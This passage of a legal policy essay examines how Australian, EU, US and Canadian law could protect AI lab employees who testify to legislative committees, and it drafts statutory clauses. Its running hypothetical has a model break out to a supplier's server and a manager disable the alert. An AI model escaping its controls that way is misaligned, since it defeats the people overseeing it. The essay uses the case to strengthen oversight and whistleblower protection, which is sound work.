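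In April 2016 Deltour went on trial in Luxembourg after a complaint by PwC and faced a possible prison sentence, as The Parliament Magazine reported. The committee's chair publicly supported him and said the committee's conclusions had drawn on his testimony, according to EU Reporter's *#LuxLeaks* (2016). The charges arose from the original leak, so the Australian rule would probably not have stopped the trial either. Even a committee that is grateful for an engineer's evidence may be unable to protect her from prosecution over how she obtained it.

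In 2012 the European Parliament proposed a stronger inquiry law that would have required witnesses to answer fully and truthfully. Member states would have punished witnesses who lied or refused to answer without good reason. The Council of the European Union's *European Parliament's right of inquiry* (2015) reproduces the text, which protects commercial interests and intellectual property but gives witnesses no immunity from lawsuits. The proposal would also have replaced their right to a closed hearing with a right to have the committee consider a request for one.

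That proposal would have left an engineer worse off, because she would have had to answer questions without any protection against legal action by her employer. By 2021 neither the Council nor the Commission had consented to a change, according to *The European Parliament's investigative powers* (2021). If negotiations resume, the Parliament should ask for witness immunity along with any power to compel testimony.

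### Whether Congress could override state claims

The US Congress could probably give witnesses immunity from state contract and trade secret claims, but it would have to pass a statute. A committee's promise would not bind a state court, and the Speech or Debate Clause covers only members.

Such a statute has a precedent. In the early 1950s a man named Adams told a Senate committee that he had run a gambling business, and Maryland used his testimony to convict him. A federal law barred the use of a congressional witness's testimony against him in a criminal case "in any court". In Adams v Maryland (1954), the US Supreme Court held that this included state courts, and reversed the conviction. The law rested on Congress's power to obtain evidence. Congress could rely on the same power, and on its power over interstate commerce, to bar civil claims against lab staff.

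Congress has already limited both trade secret and contract claims. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people who report suspected violations in confidence immunity under state and federal trade secret law. The Speak Out Act of 2022 stops companies from enforcing some nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual harassment or assault. A law for congressional witnesses would go further than either, because it would cover public testimony about conduct that might be lawful.

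A lab would probably reply that the law had taken its property. In Ruckelshaus v Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses a secret after promising confidentiality. Even if a lab won such a claim, the government would pay, and the witness would keep her immunity. Congress could reduce the cost by requiring committees to hear technical secrets in private unless publication was necessary.

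State legislatures have less power than Congress to protect witnesses. California could stop a lab from suing in contract over testimony in Sacramento, but it could not stop the lab from suing under federal trade secret law. The Constitution also limits the power of states, but not of Congress, to impair existing contracts. Since labs can sue under both state and federal law, a federal statute would protect their staff much better.

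### The engineer from first email to dismissal

In April the Sydney engineer emails a senator. If she writes only that her lab has a safety problem, her email looks like the general correspondence that the Australian Parliament lists as outside the privilege. If she asks the senator to question the industry minister about the supplier's server, it looks like one of the protected examples, a letter that seeks parliamentary action and is directly connected with proceedings.

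This guidance does not bind a judge, and a court might find that absolute privilege did not cover what she sent, as in David Armstrong's case. In her first email, she should therefore ask for a specific action and leave out the technical details.

A Senate committee invites her in May, and she testifies in person in Canberra in June. She says that a named manager switched off an alert after the model reached the server. This is her best-protected disclosure. In Australia, the manager cannot sue her for defamation, and the lab cannot use her evidence to prove that she broke her agreement. The manager may reply to the committee. But no Australian court has yet ruled on a contract claim of this kind, and the lab's American parent could still try to sue in California.

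Suppose a lab employee attaches three documents to her evidence. The first is a timeline of the incident that she wrote for the committee, so the 1987 Act clearly covers it. The other two are server logs. She copied one in March for her own reassurance and the other in May, after the committee invited her to give evidence. The Senate would say that the immunity covers her copying the May log, but it probably does not cover her copying the March one.

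Section 17 of the 1987 Act might help her with the timeline. The committee's chair can certify that someone prepared a document to submit to the committee and did so, and a court can accept the certificate as evidence. But the lab's computers produced the logs automatically, long before any inquiry, so the chair could hardly certify that anyone prepared them for the committee.

In August the lab sends her to San Francisco for two months, and the committee asks her to answer more questions by video. Australian law still protects her in Australia, but not in California. She should get American legal advice before answering, or wait until she returns to Sydney. Waiting would not remove the risk of a lawsuit in California, but it would give her a much stronger argument that the case belonged in an Australian court.

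A reporter phones the witness in October, when she is back in Sydney. She says that she stands by her evidence, and saying so is probably safe under section 16(3). Then she describes what the model did on the supplier's server. Privilege does not protect this new account, even though it matches her testimony, and the lab may sue her for breaking her agreement. She could have referred the reporter to the committee's published transcript and said nothing else.

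Two weeks later the lab dismisses her, citing the interview. If she can show that her testimony was also a reason, the lab may have committed an offence under section 12 and a contempt of the Senate. She cannot raise a matter of privilege in the Senate herself, so she must persuade a senator to do it. She could claim compensation under the Corporations Act if she had made a protected report to a regulator and could link the dismissal to it. The interview has harmed her more than it first seemed to, because it gave the lab a reason to dismiss her that did not depend on her evidence.

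### Model weights, security flaws and biological detail

The engineer has so far disclosed information that might embarrass the lab or help a competitor. Other material could endanger people outside the dispute.

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the model can break into servers, and brings the committee a drive containing its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. If the file counts as a document, she would have immunity for delivering it even if no one in Parliament had yet decided whether it was safe to receive.

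Few committees could examine a model's weights or guard them properly. Documents that a Senate committee receives normally stay in the Senate's custody after the inquiry, so a drive holding the weights might remain there for years. Anyone who stole it would have both a valuable product and a hacking tool. The committee would learn more, at less risk, by asking independent evaluators to test the model on the lab's own computers.

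A security flaw is dangerous mainly until somebody repairs it, so if the engineer knows how the model got out, the committee could hear the method in camera and delay publishing it until the lab had fixed the flaw. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to make a repair before they publish. The committee would have to warn the lab without identifying the engineer, perhaps through a government cybersecurity agency. If the lab did nothing, the committee could publish a general warning without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

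Biological detail may never become safe to publish, but the Senate's standing orders let its President release closed evidence to researchers after 30 years. That rule suits political history but not instructions that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If a model produced such instructions, senators would need to know that this happened, whether a qualified biologist thought the instructions would work, and what the lab did next, but they would not need the instructions themselves.

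Canada once let outsiders examine secrets that the government did not want to give to a committee. In November 2009 a Commons committee asked for documents about detainees whom Canadian forces had handed over in Afghanistan. The government did not comply, even after the House ordered it to, and in April 2010 the Speaker found an apparent breach of privilege. Three of the four recognised parties then agreed to join a panel that included three justices. According to the House of Commons of Canada, the panel would decide which documents to make public and what to redact.

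A similar panel could examine dangerous AI material if it also included people who understood security or biology. But the Canadian dispute took five months just to reach the Speaker's ruling, and one party stayed out of the agreement. A legislature should appoint the panel before an incident, because an engineer who has found an unrepaired flaw cannot wait while party leaders negotiate over who may hear about it.

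### Three ways to limit the immunity

The first design follows the Australian rule and gives a witness full immunity, whatever her evidence contains. It is the easiest design for her to understand, because she does not have to decide during a hearing whether an answer contains a trade secret, or risk a trial over whether she decided correctly. It also allows the committee to hear everything she knows.

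The lab objects that one employee could reveal years of its research and leave it with no one to sue. This is reasonable when the secret has nothing to do with the incident. Full immunity also relies on the committee to refuse dangerous material, even though the witness is immune as soon as she submits it. Immunity may even encourage a nervous witness to hand over too much, since she has no legal reason to remove anything.

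The second design protects only evidence given in closed session. The lab keeps more of its secrets, and the committee can examine sensitive details without helping competitors or attackers. The engineer might also find a closed room less intimidating.

If immunity covered only evidence given in closed session, a witness could lose it by answering one question in public. The statute would have to say that she keeps it if the committee later publishes her evidence, since she cannot control that decision. Labs would have a reason to press for closed hearings, and the public might never learn of an incident such as a model reaching a supplier's server. Committees would also find it harder to test her account, because other people who knew about the incident could not hear it and respond. Closed sessions should therefore be available for details but should not be a condition of all immunity.

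Under the third design, the engineer would have immunity for describing an incident but not for handing over files. She could say that the model escaped, that an alert sounded and that a manager switched it off. The lab could still sue anyone who took its records, and the committee would not have to store model weights. The engineer would also be less tempted to copy files that could get her prosecuted.

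Her word alone might not be enough, however, if the lab denied everything. The distinction is also hard to apply. An engineer with a good memory could recite a password or several lines of code without handing over a file, while a harmless screenshot of an alert would count as a file. A court would have to classify each disclosure, and she would have to predict its decision.

The third design works only if the committee can obtain the files itself. Paul Evans, a former official of the British House of Commons, described its committees' powers to demand people and papers as almost unlimited in scope but largely unenforceable. In his *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons*, he recalled that officials discouraged committees from using these powers in case the attempt exposed their weakness. In the European Parliament (2012), the member responsible for its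 inquiry proposal similarly said that committees without sanctions lacked effective power. If a lab could ignore an order for its logs without penalty, a ban on witnesses bringing them would mostly protect the lab.

A combination would work better than any of the three alone. The engineer should have full immunity from civil claims for her spoken and written evidence, whether she gives it in public or in private. She should also have immunity for giving the committee copies of relevant records that she could lawfully open at work. Trade secrets that do not bear on the incident would still be at risk, but the committee could stop irrelevant answers and hear technical ones in private.

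Model weights, working exploits for unrepaired flaws, and instructions for making dangerous pathogens need a separate rule. A person who knowingly disclosed them outside a secure channel could face prosecution, but the lab could not sue her over it. Only a public prosecutor could bring the case, with the consent of a senior law officer. This exception would let a court examine some committee evidence, a serious drawback that is acceptable only if the list stays short and a witness can ask in advance whether her material is on it.

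### The clauses of a workable statute

The clauses below are an original proposal drawn from the laws and cases already discussed. The parts on employment and arbitration resemble the US federal AI whistleblower bill, and the part on copied records resembles the EU directive. *The inadequacy of protections for witnesses to parliamentary committee inquiries* (2024), an article about New South Wales, raises the broader question of whether protections for witnesses would still be enough if committees gained stronger powers over them.

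These clauses could come from Australian law with little change:

- The definition of proceedings in Parliament covers giving evidence, submitting documents and preparing them.
- Nobody may use the evidence in a court or tribunal to attack the witness or support a claim against her.
- Courts may not admit in camera evidence unless the committee or its House has published it.
- It is an offence to bribe or threaten a witness, or to punish her for evidence she has given or plans to give.
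- It is an offence to disclose in camera evidence without permission.
- The committee must consider her objections to questions and her requests for a closed hearing.
- People whom she seriously accuses may reply.

The rest would be additions to the Australian rule, though several have models elsewhere:

- The statute expressly bars civil claims over the evidence, including claims in contract, confidence and trade secret law. It also bars prosecutions, except for deliberate falsehood and for disclosing the listed dangerous material outside the secure channel.
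- Secrecy laws and contracts do not apply to committee evidence unless a later Act expressly mentions committees. An employee cannot waive this protection, and neither can the House.
- Private arbitrators must follow the same rules as courts. An employer may not cancel equity or reclaim severance pay because of the evidence.
- The immunity covers conversations with committee staff about possible evidence, and messages asking a member to raise a matter in Parliament.
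- It also covers copying relevant records that the employee could lawfully open, even if she had not yet heard of an inquiry. It does not cover breaking into a system or using another person's password.
- A dismissed witness can claim compensation or her job back, and the employer must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court may receive the fact and date of her evidence, and the employer's statements about it, but may not judge whether the evidence was true.
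- The committee can order a lab to preserve named records as soon as a witness identifies them, and a court can enforce the order.
- A standing panel of judges and technical experts receives the listed dangerous material through a secure channel. It tells the committee what it needs to know, and no archive rule releases the material automatically.
- The legislature pays reasonable legal costs when an employer sues or punishes a witness over her evidence.
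- Domestic courts refuse to enforce foreign judgments or awards that penalise someone for evidence to the legislature.

The clause on preliminary conversations would extend privilege to an engineer's first conversation with committee staff. Without it, she must take her greatest legal risk before she has any protection. This gap will matter more if committees rely more on informal evidence, as *Informal Evidence in Committee Inquiries* recommends.

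Labs would probably object most to the clause on copied records, because it would cover copying done before any inquiry began. They could reasonably ask that the records concern a suspected safety incident and that the employee give them only to the committee or her lawyer. The clause would then still cover the engineer's March log but not a download of the whole training code, and she would lose the protection if she sent the log to a reporter.

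The clause on legal costs would matter because an employer can use up a witness's money in a legal dispute without winning it. The Australian Senate may reimburse a witness's legal costs before its Privileges Committee if they would cause substantial hardship, but the rule does not cover a lawsuit by her employer. RNZ (2025) reported a British MP's claim that arbitration was pushing Sarah Wynn-Williams towards financial ruin. That dispute was mainly about her book, but an engineer with a good defence could face similar bills.

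The clause on foreign judgments would protect only the engineer's assets in Australia. Australia and Britain already have similar laws, which can block the enforcement of some foreign judgments in competition cases. The clause would stop the lab from using an Australian court to collect an American award from her savings in Sydney, but it would not protect her equity in the American parent or any money she kept in California. To protect those, American law would have to treat evidence given to a foreign parliament as privileged. Congress could offer this to countries that, in return, protected witnesses before congressional committees.
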